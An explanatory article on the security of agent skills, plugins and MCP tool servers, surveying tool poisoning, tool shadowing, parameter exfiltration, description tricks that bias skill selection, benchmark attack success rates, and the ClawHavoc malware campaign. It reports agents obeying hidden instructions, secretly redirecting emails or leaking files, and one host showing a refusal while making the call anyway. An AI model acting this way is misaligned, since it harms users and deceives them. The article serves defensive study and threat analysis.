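# Security and quality of agent skills, plugins and Model Context Protocol tools

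## What skills, plugins and tool servers are, and what installing one permits

An AI agent is a language model joined to a program that lets it act. The model reads a request, chooses a step such as opening a file or running a command, and uses the result to choose the next, until it finishes the task. Agents come with some general tools, and people add packages that others wrote, much as they add extensions to a web browser.

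An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a particular kind of task. A tool server is a program that provides operations the agent can call, such as a database query. Agents commonly connect to these servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A plugin is a package that installs several extensions at once. In each case, the model treats text from a third party as guidance, and code from the same party often runs with the user's permissions.

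Both formats spread fast. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and released the format as an open standard that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts several dozen agent products that have adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex. MCP's main developer kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to its release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated builds download the same kit repeatedly, so this figure gives an idea of the scale but not the number of users.

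### The parts of a skill and how an agent loads them

Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file in a skill's folder, named SKILL.md. The file opens with a short block of metadata, which must include a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. The description should explain what the skill does and when to use it. The optional fields are license, compatibility, free-form metadata, and a list of pre-approved tools. The instructions follow the metadata and are written in ordinary prose, with no restrictions on format. The folder may also hold scripts for the agent to run, reference documents for it to consult, and assets such as templates.

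An agent with a hundred skills can't keep all of this in its context, the text that the model has before it when it picks its next step. So it loads skills in stages:

1. At startup the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill, at about 100 tokens each (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word).
2. When a task seems to match a description, the agent reads the whole of SKILL.md. The specification recommends keeping the instructions under 5,000 tokens.
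3. Scripts, reference documents and assets come in only when the task calls for them.

The model decides whether a skill matches the user's request. Li and colleagues write this decision as a function *r*(*q*, *m*), which takes the request *q* and the skill's metadata *m* and returns 1 (load the skill) or 0 (don't load it). The user supplies *q*, and the skill's author writes *m*, which is all the model knows about the skill at that point. Li and colleagues overstate the author's control when they say that the author controls both inputs.

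Scripts work differently from instructions. Li and colleagues note that when the agent runs a script, only the output enters the context, not the source code. The model can therefore act on a result without seeing the code that produced it.

The metadata has no list of permissions like a phone app's. The nearest thing is the experimental field `allowed-tools`, which names tools the skill may use without asking. For example, `Bash(git:*)` pre-approves commands of the version-control program git. The specification does not forbid a skill from using tools left off the list, and products handle the field differently. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code applies it, while Anthropic's kit for building agents ignores it.

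### An MCP connection

MCP divides the work between a host, clients and servers. The host is the AI application, such as the code editor Visual Studio Code, and a server is a program that offers tools and data. The host creates a separate component, called a client, to handle the connection to each server. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, an editor runs two clients, one connected to the error-tracking service Sentry and the other to a server for local files.

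The client first sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tool definitions. Each definition contains a name, a plain-language description and an input schema that specifies the parameters the tool accepts. The sample tool in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) is named `get_weather` and has a one-line description and a schema that requires a location. The host gathers the definitions from all its servers and makes them available to the model. If the user asks about the weather in New York, the model picks the tool and fills in the location. The client then sends a `tools/call` request, and the server replies that it is 72°F and partly cloudy. This reply also goes to the model, so text from the server reaches the model twice, first in the tool's description and then in the result.

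What a server can access depends heavily on where it runs. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) describes how a client launches a local server as a subprocess, a program that another program starts, and exchanges lines of text with it on the same computer. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that such a server may have direct access to the user's system. Installing one amounts to running a stranger's command. For that reason, Model Context Protocol's proposal 1024, *MCP client security requirements for local server*, requires clients with one-click installation to apply security controls before they execute anything. Visual Studio Code and Cursor show a consent dialog at that point.

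A remote server runs on its operator's machines, and the client reaches it over the web. It cannot open files on the user's disk by itself, but it receives the arguments of each call and whatever access the user has granted to an online account. That access may be extensive if the account holds a company's email or code.

The conversation is supposed to stay with the host, and Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) lists it as a design principle that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into one another. But the model writes the arguments of a tool call with the whole conversation in its context, so any part of the conversation can reach a server through them. The protocol recommends that clients show the user those arguments before making the call and that a human always be able to refuse it. Both are a "SHOULD" in the specification rather than a "MUST",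 so a client can skip them and still conform.

Plugins package other components rather than adding a third mechanism. A plugin for Claude Code, for instance, can bundle skills, MCP server settings, commands, definitions of helper agents, and hooks, which are commands that the host runs automatically when a certain event occurs. Installing one plugin may add all of these at once.

### One harmless skill, from installation to execution

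For example, a skill that extracts tables from PDF files, similar to the one in the specification, could contain a SKILL.md file and one script, `extract.py`. In this example, the user wants the tables from an invoice and runs a coding agent on a laptop with no sandbox (an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach).

| Step | What happens | What comes within the skill's reach |
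|---|---|---|
| Installation | The user copies the folder to the place where the agent looks for skills. No code runs. | Nothing yet |
| Startup | The agent loads the name and description. | The model's context: the author's text is there in every session, whatever the task |
| Match | The user mentions a PDF, and the agent reads all of SKILL.md. | Through the model: the conversation, the files that the agent can open, and its tools, including any that use the network |
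| Script | The agent runs `extract.py` on the invoice. | Directly: the user's files, saved passwords and keys, environment variables (settings that often hold credentials) and the network. Of the conversation, only what the agent passes along or the host saves to disk |
| Result | The output returns to the model. | The model's next steps, through the text of the output |
| Later sessions | Any files that the script or the agent wrote remain. | Standing instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, which agents read at startup |

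The harmless skill uses almost none of this access because it only reads one file and writes another. But its folder contains nothing that a computer could use to enforce that limit, so a hostile skill with the same name and description would get the same access.

How much of the table applies depends on the product. Li and colleagues point out that the same SKILL.md runs in a sandbox when a developer uses it through Anthropic's hosted service, but with the user's full privileges in Claude Code on a laptop. Claude Code now offers optional file and network isolation, which it did not when the format came out.

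### The consent gap, prompt injection and three sources of harm

The consent gap is the difference between what a user thinks they approved and what the installed extension can do. Li and colleagues define it as the set of actions open to the agent, such as file operations, network calls and starting other programs, that the skill does not declare in its description and optional fields. The user sees only the declared actions but permits every action open to the agent. The person who installed the PDF skill thinks they approved PDF extraction, but they also gave it permission to read their login keys.

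They add that the grant carries over to every later session and applies equally to reading a file and deleting one. It also remains in force after the skill is edited, because it is tied to the skill's identity rather than to one version of its text.

This account is too strong for a host that asks the user before running each command. Some hosts must ask, because otherwise a field for pre-approved tools would have no purpose. But asking gives limited protection. The prompt shows a command such as `python scripts/extract.py invoice.pdf`, which looks the same whether the script reads one invoice or copies every key on the disk. People also tire of prompts and click through them, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) call consent fatigue in *Agent Skills in the Wild*.

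A skill can do harm even without a script, because its text can contain a prompt injection. Prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it, to make the model follow the writer's instructions against the user's wishes. In the familiar case, the text is in a web page or email that the agent was only meant to read. Databases had a similar weakness. Li and colleagues recall that programmers fixed it by sending commands and values to the database through separate channels, so that a value can never become part of a command. A language model has no such separation because it receives everything as one stream of text.

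Malicious instructions are harder to spot in a skill than on a web page. An instruction to the agent looks out of place among a web page's information, but a skill consists entirely of instructions, so an added line telling the agent to attach a configuration file to every report looks like the rest. An attacker can also put such a line in an MCP tool definition, which is known as tool poisoning.

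The authority of a skill's text is less certain than some of the literature suggests. The published specification assigns skills no rank, although Li and colleagues claim that it places an active skill above the user, at the level of the operator, the company that deploys the agent. Anthropic does say that its agent loads skill names and descriptions into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before any conversation. Models differ in whether they then follow the skill or the user, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

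Liu and colleagues describe three kinds of adversary who can make an extension harmful. A malicious author writes a hostile skill from the start. A compromised supplier is an honest one whose account, code repository or dependencies an attacker has taken over. A careless developer means no harm but writes insecure code or asks for more access than the task needs. Checking an author's reputation helps somewhat against malicious authors, but not against a compromised supplier, because the reputation is the honest supplier's and not the attacker's. Carelessness and compromise can also combine, as when a developer's script installs the newest release of a library each time it runs. Anyone who takes over that library can then run code on the machine of every user of the skill.

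### Compared with browser extensions and software packages

Browser extensions and packages from npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, also put strangers' code on a user's machine. Liu and colleagues grade the formats as follows.

| Format | Access of its code | Vetting before publication | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser extensions | Sandboxed | Moderate | None |
| npm packages | Full | Minimal | None |
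| MCP servers | Full | Minimal | Varies |
| Agent skills | Full | Minimal | High |

These are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and "full" access for skills assumes a host without a sandbox. A sandbox and moderate vetting don't guarantee safety. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research that found 4,410 Chrome extensions stealing search queries.

A skill is therefore about as exposed as an npm package in terms of access and vetting, but it differs in autonomy. A package runs when a programmer's code calls it, while a model selects a skill whose description seems to fit the task, and the skill's instructions then shape what the model does next. Badhe and Tiwari (2026) conclude in *Agent Skill Security* that digital signatures and similar defences can prove that nobody altered a package after its author signed it, but cannot predict how its text will affect a model's reasoning.

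ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI ran from 2023 until April 9, 2024, had a more restrictive design. They share only a name with today's plugins. They ran entirely on the provider's servers, and each had to declare its operations in a typed list. The model could call nothing outside that list, and OpenAI reviewed every plugin before publication. Li and colleagues attribute the system's low adoption to the programming it required and its inability to express procedures with many steps. Skills removed both obstacles, but they also dropped the binding list of operations.

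### Registries that host files and registries that point to them

People find extensions through registries, which are public catalogues. Some registries, such as npm and its Python counterpart, PyPI, host the files, so users download the registry's own copy. Other registries only index repositories that belong to other people. Removing a listing from an index leaves the files online under their owner's control, and the owner can change the files after they are listed.

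The skill catalogues skills.rest and skillsmp.com gather their listings from public repositories, and neither requires a security review. In December 2025, Liu and colleagues collected 27,365 listings from skills.rest and 15,082 from skillsmp.com. Of these 42,447 listings, 7,353 (17.3%) led to a repository that no longer existed. After the team also removed duplicates, near-empty files and skills not written in English, 31,132 remained. Listing counts are therefore well above the number of distinct, working skills.

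Those counts date from two months after skills first appeared. Later in 2026, Li and colleagues put the number of packages in community marketplaces in the hundreds of thousands. Users typically install MCP servers straight from the source repository, without going through a registry or any central review.

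## How a skill or tool description changes what an agent does

A skill or tool server can change what an agent does before any of its code runs, because its description is already in the model's context. The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this on April 1, 2025, with a tool that adds two numbers and whose description also contained instructions for the model. When a user of the code editor Cursor asked for a sum, the agent opened the user's private login key and passed its contents to the tool's server. Invariant Labs named this attack tool poisoning in its *MCP Security Notification* (2025).

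Invariant Labs was also promoting its own security software for agents. A demonstration doesn't show how often an attack works, but several academic groups have since measured that. Their results are easier to understand once you know how the text reaches the model.

### How the text reaches the model

Suppose a user connects a calculator server that offers one tool, `add`. The tool's description says that it adds two numbers, but also tells the assistant to end every reply with the word "marigold". This instruction is harmless, but a hostile one would reach the assistant the same way, through the tool's description.

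1. The client fetches the tool's definition from the server. Nobody has added anything yet.
2. The user asks for the capital of Portugal, and the host builds a request to the model. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, describe its three parts: the host's system prompt, a list of all available tools, and the conversation so far. The marigold sentence is in the tool list, and the user's question is in the conversation.
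3. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens and produces its reply from the whole sequence. If it follows the extra sentence, it answers "Lisbon. Marigold."
4. The host displays the reply. Its log shows no tool call, because the question needed no arithmetic.

To confirm the cause, the user can disconnect the server and ask again in a new conversation. The old conversation is a poor test because the model may keep imitating its earlier replies, which are still in the context.

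In a skill, a sentence's effect depends on where the author puts it. *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) notes that the description goes into the system prompt, so a marigold sentence there could affect every session. The same sentence in the body of SKILL.md has no effect until the agent opens the file.

### Why the model has no dependable marker of authority

Hosts mark the system prompt, the user's messages and the output of tools with different labels, and developers train models to give some of them more weight than others. This helps, but the labels only influence the model's reply, so a persuasive sentence under a low-ranking label can still override a higher-ranking instruction. An operating system's permissions, by contrast, block a program from writing to a protected file.

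The labels also fit extensions badly because they depend on where the host put a piece of text and don't show who wrote it, which the user's safety depends on. The host puts a stranger's skill description in the system prompt, so it gets the same label as the host's own rules.

Deleting every instruction from tool descriptions wouldn't work, because the model has to follow some instructions from strangers to use their tools. For example, a description may tell the model to write dates with the year first, and an agent that ignored this would get the call wrong.

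A language model responds to text mainly based on its content and has no reliable way to check its origin. In *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that models trust anything that can send them convincing text, which exaggerates the problem, since the experiments below include many attacks that models ignored. He also points out that the weakness arises wherever an agent has tools and reads text from untrusted sources, not only in MCP. For example, an agent with access to someone's WhatsApp account could come across hostile instructions in an ordinary incoming message, without any malicious server.

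### Biased choice of a tool or skill

An agent picks a skill largely by its description, so even an honest mistake in the description can affect its choice. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, warns that a wrong or incomplete description can lead the agent to pick the wrong skill or miss the right one.

A skill's description gives an agent limited information for deciding which skill to use. *Skill Roulette* (2026) cites a benchmark of 80,000 skills in which search systems were 37 to 44 percentage points less accurate without access to the skills' full instructions. Agents usually lack that access too when they choose a skill.

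A skill's author can exploit this by adding one sentence to its description. For *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) made four altered copies of each of 100 skills from ClawHub, the registry of the OpenClaw agent. The copies did the same thing as the original, but each had an extra sentence in its description that exaggerated the skill's abilities, directed the agent to prefer it, claimed it was actively maintained or claimed it was trustworthy. An agent then chose between the original and one copy for a suitable task. With five tasks per skill, there were 2,000 trials for each of four models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B.

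The agent chose the altered copy in 77.6% of trials on average, compared with about 50% expected if the wording had made no difference. Exaggerated abilities and direct orders worked best, but the softer claims also shifted the choice.

The experiment shows that adding a sentence can sway an agent's choice between equally good skills, which is easier than making it choose a worse skill over a better one. None of the four added sentences was neutral, so part of the effect may come from the description being longer. But an attacker can create these conditions by copying a popular skill and adding a sentence to its description.

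A skill must first turn up in a search, which Saha and colleagues also tested. Many registries convert the query and the skill's text into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and rank skills by how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. The researchers appended about 20 tokens to each SKILL.md, roughly 1% of an average file. They built this addition one token at a time, keeping the candidates that scored highest for a query such as "email" or "travel".

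When OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small produced the vectors, the altered file scored higher than the original in 86% of cases. Ranked against the 20 leading skills in its category, it reached the top ten in 80% of cases and the top three in 56%. The top-three figure is more impressive because the top ten covers about half of the list.

Downloads give established skills some protection. Saha and colleagues approximated ClawHub's ranking with this score for a skill *s* and a query *q*:

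*S*(*s*, *q*) = *S*<sub>lex</sub>(*s*, *q*) + *S*<sub>vec</sub>(*s*, *q*) + 0.08 log(1 + downloads)

The first term measures matching words and the second measures similar meaning. Because of the logarithm, the protection grows slowly as downloads increase. With natural logarithms, the average ClawHub skill's 579 downloads add 0.51 to its score, while the most popular skill in the sample has about seventy times as many downloads (41,665), which add only 0.85. When the researchers gave the altered skills an average download count, they beat the baseline in 74% of cases. In a separate test with the 50 newest skills on ClawHub, altered versions with no downloads won in 94% of cases at launch but in only 40% after an hour of download counts.

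The host sometimes runs a different tool from the one the model selected. Li and Gao connected Cursor to two servers whose tools had the same name. Cursor ran the tool that came first in its list, even when the model had selected the other one.

### Altered parameters

Invariant Labs' `add` tool took two numbers and a free-text field named `sidenote`. Its description contained instructions to fill that field with the contents of two private files and not tell the user. When the user asked for a sum, the model first read the files into its context with Cursor's own file-reading tool. It then called `add` with the two numbers and put the files' contents in `sidenote`. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog didn't show the full input, even in the expanded view.

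Similarly, if the harmless calculator had a field for the user's favourite colour, the model could pass along a colour mentioned earlier in the conversation with the numbers. Banning such fields would break legitimate tools. For example, a search tool may work better if it receives a description of what the user is trying to find out, so its developer may reasonably add a text field for that.

Li and Gao tested poisoned tools in four hosts: Cursor, the coding agents Windsurf and Cline, and Anthropic's desktop application Claude Desktop. They combined the first three with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Desktop with Sonnet 4 alone, which makes ten pairs of host and model. Each pair got five runs per attack. Some attacks used the tool's description. Others used a false error message, in which the tool claimed to have failed because a parameter was missing. Averaging their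 results over the ten pairs gives these success rates:

| What the attack exploited | Text in the description | Text in an error message |
|---|---|---|
| The host's built-in tools, such as file reading | 84% | 96% |
| The contents of the request, such as the conversation | 82% | 94% |
| Tools from MCP servers | 60% | 74% |

Li and Gao ran these trials to show that the attacks were feasible, and the samples are too small to support stronger conclusions. If an attack succeeded in all five runs for a pair, its true success rate for that pair could be only a little over half. Still, attacks through error messages succeeded more often in all three rows, so a user who reads every description before connecting a server has checked only part of the text the server can send to the model.

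GPT-4o ignored the instructions more often than the other two models. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes identified them as abnormal in its displayed reasoning but followed them anyway, stating that it was better to proceed.

### Altered use of another tool

In tool shadowing, the description of one tool changes how the agent uses another, trusted tool. Invariant Labs showed this in a second experiment with Cursor, connecting it to a trusted server that could send email and a hostile server that offered a tool for adding numbers. The description of the hostile tool included a rule about who should receive emails. When the user asked the agent to email a particular person, the agent sent the message to the attacker's address instead and didn't mention the change in the conversation.

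The adding tool never ran. A user checking the log would have seen a single call to the trusted email tool, with no sign of a problem except in its arguments. The two servers had no direct contact, as is intended in MCP, but the model's context contained both servers' descriptions.

Willison describes a later demonstration by Invariant Labs with a real WhatsApp server. A second server offered a "fact of the day" tool and changed the tool's description after the user had approved it. The new description made the agent redirect outgoing WhatsApp messages to another number and add the user's message history. A long run of spaces pushed the stolen messages out of view in Cursor's approval window.

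Li and Gao repeated the email experiment on their ten pairs. It worked in most combinations with Cursor, Windsurf and Cline, though GPT-4o in Windsurf was an exception. Claude Desktop was the only host that checked the arguments. It blocked some calls, but for others it displayed a refusal and made the call anyway.

The largest test of this kind is *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built on 45 real MCP servers and 353 of their tools. Each of its 1,348 test cases pairs an ordinary request with a poisoned tool definition. The researchers placed the definition in the system prompt among the server's genuine tools, gave the model the request and recorded which tool it called and with what arguments. They counted an attack as successful only if the model used a genuine tool to carry out the harmful action, so every success is a case of shadowing.

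Across 20 model settings, 36.5% of the attacks succeeded. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, at 72.8%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet came to 34.3% and GPT-3.5-turbo to 14.9%. The three types of attack compared as follows:

- Changing an argument of a call that the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, worked in 46.7% of cases.
- Adding a harmful call when the user asked for the poisoned tool's apparent function worked in 36.7%.
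- Adding a harmful call when the user asked for something else worked in 26.7%.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed argument is hard to notice because the call matches what the user asked for. Models seldom recognised any of these attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in fewer than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually carried on with the user's request. In 18.9% of the failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself, which is not a safe outcome even though the benchmark counts it as a failed attack.

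Wang and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable, because they follow instructions better. Their data support this for reasoning, where a model works through a problem before answering. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3 raised the attack success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points at all four sizes tested. The effect of size is much less clear. With reasoning on, the rates were 41.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 27.1% for 14 billion, 58.5% for 32 billion and 50.6% for 235 billion. Some attacks may also fail on weak models because the models can't carry out the instructions.

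Wang and colleagues then took attack texts from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that hides instructions in tool output, and moved them into tool descriptions. These attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time against Qwen3-8B with reasoning, compared with 41.8% for the attacks written for MCPTox. Their explanation is that tool output is the newest text in the context, while a description sits among many others and must relate to the user's request to have any effect. A model's score on one kind of injection is therefore a poor guide to its score on another. Adding stock phrases that demand obedience raised the success rate by only 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points.

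### Added actions

An agent may also do the user's task correctly and then do something the user didn't ask for. The marigold calculator is a mild case. Skill-Inject tests severe cases, with instructions to delete files, send out private data or encrypt documents as ransomware does.

Schmotz and colleagues inserted hostile lines into 23 working skills, including skills for documents, payments and healthcare. Thirty of the insertions were plainly harmful, and another 41 were contextual, meaning they could be legitimate in some settings. The researchers combined the insertions with ordinary user tasks to make 202 pairs, then ran the pairs in coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

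The table gives results for the plainly harmful instructions. The first column of figures is the success rate in single runs. The second is the share of instructions that succeeded at least once when the researchers tried five positions in the skill file.

| Model | Single run | At least one of five positions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% |
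| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% |

The columns come from different sets of instructions and different automated judges, so the gaps between them are approximate. An instruction's position in the file mattered a good deal, but changing the user's task made no significant difference. This helps an attacker, who controls the file but can't know what the user will ask for.

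Hiding the harmful part in a script raised the attacks' success rate from 53.7% to 62.8% for plainly harmful instructions and from 53.8% to 71.8% for contextual ones. The agent often ran the script without reading it.

Schmotz and colleagues found that an injection in a skill's body worked more often when the description also contained a sentence supporting it. Their table shows the success rate across three models rising from 38.7% to 52.8%, although the paper's text gives a smaller gain of 10.6 points. The extra sentence helped even when the system prompt warned against the action. It probably works because the model reads the description before starting the task, so the harmful step already looks like a normal part of what the skill does.

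### Why skills are harder to judge than web pages

A developer can defend against injections in web pages by training the model to treat a page only as information, or by building a filter that looks for instructions where there should be none. Both defences are imperfect, and neither suits a skill, because a skill consists of instructions.

Schmotz and colleagues point out that a defence for skills would have to separate good instructions from bad ones, which often can't be told apart by their wording. In one of their examples, a presentation skill includes an instruction to upload each edited file to a backup server. The agent should obey in a company that runs that server and requires backups, but if a stranger owns the server, obeying lets the stranger steal the user's documents.

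Skill-Inject tests whether models can distinguish these settings. It pairs each contextual instruction with one policy that permits the action and one that forbids it, and includes one or neither in the system prompt. With no policy, agents carried out between 41.0% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 79.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) of the instructions. These percentages aren't purely failure rates, because an agent without a policy can't know whether the backup server is approved.

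The results with a policy are more informative. Averaged over GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-mini, with the injection in the skill's body only, they were:

- 46.8% with no policy
- 43.1% with a policy that permitted the action
- 26.1% with a policy that forbade it.

An agent that applied the policies perfectly would act 100% of the time when it had permission and 0% when it didn't. For these agents, the difference was 17 percentage points. They broke an explicit prohibition in about a quarter of cases, and they were slightly less likely to act with permission than when permission was neither given nor denied. Schmotz and colleagues found this last pattern mainly in the Claude models, which suggests that some of those models' caution comes from a general suspicion of the subject rather than a judgement about the particular case. That suspicion protects users from attacks but makes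 the agent worse at following a company's real procedures.

### How much depends on the host

The same poisoned tool can have different effects in different products. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested four attacks on seven hosts in November 2025. It rated a result unsafe if the attack went through undetected, partial if the attack ran with warnings or limits, and safe if the host or its model prevented it.

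| Host | Reads private files | Logs the user's tool calls | Creates a phishing link | Runs a remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |
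| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, but their design can't support so strong a claim because the clients didn't all run the same model. Claude Desktop, Continue and Claude Code ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Cursor used several models under its default setting, Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro and Langflow used an older Claude model. Cursor's poor results could come from the client, its models or both.

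Much of the protection also came from the models. Huang and colleagues attribute the three safe results for file reading to refusals by Sonnet 4.5. Two of the safe results for phishing came from Claude Code and Gemini CLI, which run in a text terminal and, the researchers say, can't produce a disguised link. In the remote-script test, Cursor and Cline ran the script when the user explicitly told them to, which is less alarming than running it unprompted.

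The host makes some difference, though. With the same model, Sonnet 4.5, Claude Desktop and Continue were safe against the file-reading attack, while Claude Code was only partly safe. Of the seven hosts, Cline and Gemini CLI partly checked tool descriptions before giving them to the model, and the other five did not check them at all.

### What better-trained models can and cannot settle

There is a good case for leaving much of the defence to training. In Skill-Inject, plainly harmful instructions succeeded in 8.5% to 68.3% of single runs, depending on the model, though the models date from roughly the same period. Size doesn't explain the range, since Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted them much better than the larger Sonnet 4.5. Developers can evidently make models much more resistant. A more resistant model also protects users in every host that adopts it, and they don't have to read descriptions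 or inspect arguments.

An attack with a low success rate per attempt can still be likely to succeed over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When *p* is 1%, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

Treating the attempts in Skill-Inject as independent overestimates the chance that at least one succeeds. Opus 4.5's single-run success rate of 15.9% would imply a 58% chance of at least one success in five attempts, but Skill-Inject reports 19.4%. For GPT-5.2, the same calculation gives 64%, compared with an observed 38.9%. These gaps are large even allowing for the different sets of instructions. A model that resists an instruction in one position seems likely to resist it in the others too.

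This is only modestly reassuring, because attackers can privately test many versions of their wording on the same model and publish the one that works. Schmotz and colleagues say that their own attacks were simple and that an attacker who tailored the text to one model and task might do much better. Even an attack that rarely works can harm many people if the user base is large. If 10,000 people each load a hostile skill once and it works 1% of the time, it harms about 100 of them.

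Training also can't supply missing facts, such as whether a particular company has approved a particular backup server. A well-trained model may pause for confirmation, which is an improvement, but someone still has to provide a trustworthy answer. Schmotz and colleagues therefore argue for explicit authorisation of actions with outside effects, in addition to training. Their evidence supports this for contextual instructions. Better training could still help a lot with plainly harmful instructions, which a model can refuse without extra facts.

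The rates above don't show how the models of autumn 2026 would fare. MCPTox tested models from 2025 and earlier, the newest models in Skill-Inject date from around the turn of 2026, and developers have since released successors. A system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model, fills this gap only if it states how many attempts the attacker had and whether the attacker could revise the text after each failure. The five-position test in Skill-Inject allowed five attempts but no changes to the wording. The location of the hostile text matters just as much, because a low success rate for injections in web pages doesn't imply a low rate for injections in a skill file, which is meant to give the agent instructions.

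## What malicious skills have done and how common they are

Criminals were uploading malicious skills to public registries within months of the format's release. The best-known campaign, ClawHavoc, came to light in early February 2026. It used ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. The campaign relied more on tricking the people who installed the skills than on tricking the model.

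### ClawHavoc, from lure to theft

The Hacker News reported that anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub. The attackers uploaded cryptocurrency wallet trackers, YouTube summarizers, trading bots, updaters and tools whose names misspelled ClawHub, such as "clawhubb". Their documentation looked professional, but under "Prerequisites" they told users to install something else first.

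VirusTotal is a service that checks files with many antivirus engines. Its *From Automation to Infection* (2026) follows one of these skills, called "Yahoo Finance", through to its final step.

1. The user downloads the skill. The package holds almost no code, and no antivirus engine flags it.
2. SKILL.md tells the user to install a required program. Windows users must download an archive from a GitHub account, open it with the password "openclaw" and run the program inside. Mac users must run a script from a text-sharing site.
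3. The Mac script is encoded, so a reader can't easily see what it does. It downloads a second program from the attackers' server and runs it.
4. That program is a variant of Atomic Stealer, which collects passwords, browser cookies, saved logins and cryptocurrency wallets.

According to The Hacker News, criminals can rent Atomic Stealer for $500 to $1,000 a month. A separate Windows program records keystrokes to capture passwords and API keys, including those the agent already has.

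The skill contains directions to the malware but not the malware itself, so an antivirus scan of the folder finds nothing. Training a model to resist injections doesn't help either if a person pastes the command. An agent that sets up the skill for the user might run the command itself.

Two other skills on ClawHub, both for trading, hid a reverse shell in otherwise working code. A reverse shell is a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's computer. Another skill sent OpenClaw's credentials file to an outside address. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026), published a few days after its first post, described skills that spread to other systems or changed the agent's behavior in later sessions.

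### Why the ClawHavoc counts differ

In the first widely reported count, the security company Koi Security found 341 malicious skills out of 2,857 on ClawHub, or 11.9%, according to The Hacker News. Of these, 335 used fake prerequisites to install Atomic Stealer, and Koi named only that group ClawHavoc.

By February 2, VirusTotal had analysed more than 3,016 OpenClaw skills and found 314 malicious ones from a single account, "hightower6eu". These used the same archive password, program name and script site as the skills in Koi's report. The two counts probably include many of the same skills, so adding them would count those skills twice.

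Later totals are higher. One is 824, but it can't be compared with Koi's 341 without knowing how many skills were examined. Xcitium's *OpenClaw's Top Skill* (February 23, 2026) reports 1,184 malicious packages. It describes packages that stole login keys and opened reverse shells, so its total isn't simply an update of Koi's count of Atomic Stealer skills.

The registry was also growing fast. Snyk (2026), which sells security software, found that people were publishing fewer than 50 skills a day in mid-January and more than 500 a day by early February. At 500 a day, about 10,000 new skills would have appeared in the three weeks before Xcitium's post, so the number of malicious skills could have more than tripled while their share of the registry fell.

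ClawHub now has VirusTotal scan every skill published there, according to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*. But in June 2026, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more malicious skills, including two that stole data from Macs.

### A study of 98,380 skills

Koi's 11.9% describes one registry in the middle of an attack. A study with a much wider base is Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, then narrowed them down in three stages:

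1. **Static analysis**, which inspects files without running them. The team searched for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that reads passwords or downloads and runs a remote script. GPT-5.2 also read the instructions for attempts to override the user or hide text. This left 4,287 skills, or 4.4%.
2. **Running the skills.** Each of the 4,287 ran in an isolated container with fake keys as bait and a limit of 60 seconds. In 762 cases the monitoring picked up at least one warning sign, such as a skill sending the bait to an outside address or contacting a domain it hadn't mentioned.
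3. **Manual review.** Two researchers separately compared what each of the 762 skills claimed to do with what it did. They confirmed 157 as malicious.

Most of the 605 skills that were not confirmed as malicious at this last stage were harmless tools with security functions, such as password managers and programs for authorised penetration testing. The 157 confirmed malicious skills are 0.16% of the collection.

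This share is a lower bound. The team didn't run the 94,093 skills that static analysis had passed, apart from a small sample for a test set, so a hostile skill that matched none of the patterns was counted as harmless. Sixty seconds is also too short to catch a skill that waits for a certain date or a certain kind of computer.

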